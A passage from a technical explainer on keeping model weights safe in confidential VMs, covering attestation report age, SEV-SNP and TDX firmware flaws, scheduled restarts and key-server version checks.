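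### The risk of never restarting

Restarts are inconvenient, so an owner may want to keep a job on one host for as long as possible. The longer the job stays there, the older its attestation report gets and the more likely it is that someone will find a flaw in the host's firmware.

New flaws appear often enough for this to matter to a job that runs for months. Google Cloud published bulletins about flaws affecting SEV-SNP on four dates between February 2024 and April 2026, and one about TDX in February 2026. One of the flaws announced in April 2026 concerned the hardware that controls which memory a device can access, and could have let a malicious hypervisor write into a confidential VM's memory.

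Google says it has fixed these flaws on the affected servers. For a serious flaw announced in February 2025, it also published the minimum versions that customers should see in their attestation reports: 4 for the bootloader, 24 for the SNP firmware and 219 for the microcode. A customer whose latest report is older than the fix needs a new report, which the VM can request while running.

A new attestation report may show that the host is still out of date, in which case the job has to move or restart. A restart also removes any changes an attacker made to the old VM's memory, though malicious changes in a checkpoint could survive.

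Live migration could therefore leave some owners with older evidence. A SEV-SNP job on Google Cloud has to stop for host maintenance, and the key server can check the new firmware at each restart. A TDX job on Azure might move between hosts for months without stopping. Migration could let the operator keep the firmware more up to date, but the key server would receive evidence of the updates only if it requested new reports.

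The owner can set a maximum age for every VM instead of waiting for the operator. In the example, restarting the training job once every 30 days would take about 14 minutes, or 0.03% of the time. A company with four model servers could replace one every 42 hours without users noticing, so that none was more than a week old. After a serious flaw, it could replace them all within an hour if enough patched hosts were available.

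Regular restarts happen too often for a person to approve each one, so the key server has to decide automatically whether to release the weights. Someone must promptly raise the minimum versions it accepts when vendors publish fixes, for GPUs as well as CPUs. Otherwise the key server will keep releasing the weights to hosts with known flaws, because those hosts can still produce fresh, valid attestation reports.

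Enforcing a maximum age also depends on the old VM shutting down. The VM's own software can shut it down, but a hostile hypervisor could pause the VM just before the deadline and keep it paused. The owner can refuse to send an expired VM more requests, training data or keys, but the weights it already holds will stay in its memory. If someone later finds a way to read memory on that host, the attacker can resume or examine the VM then.
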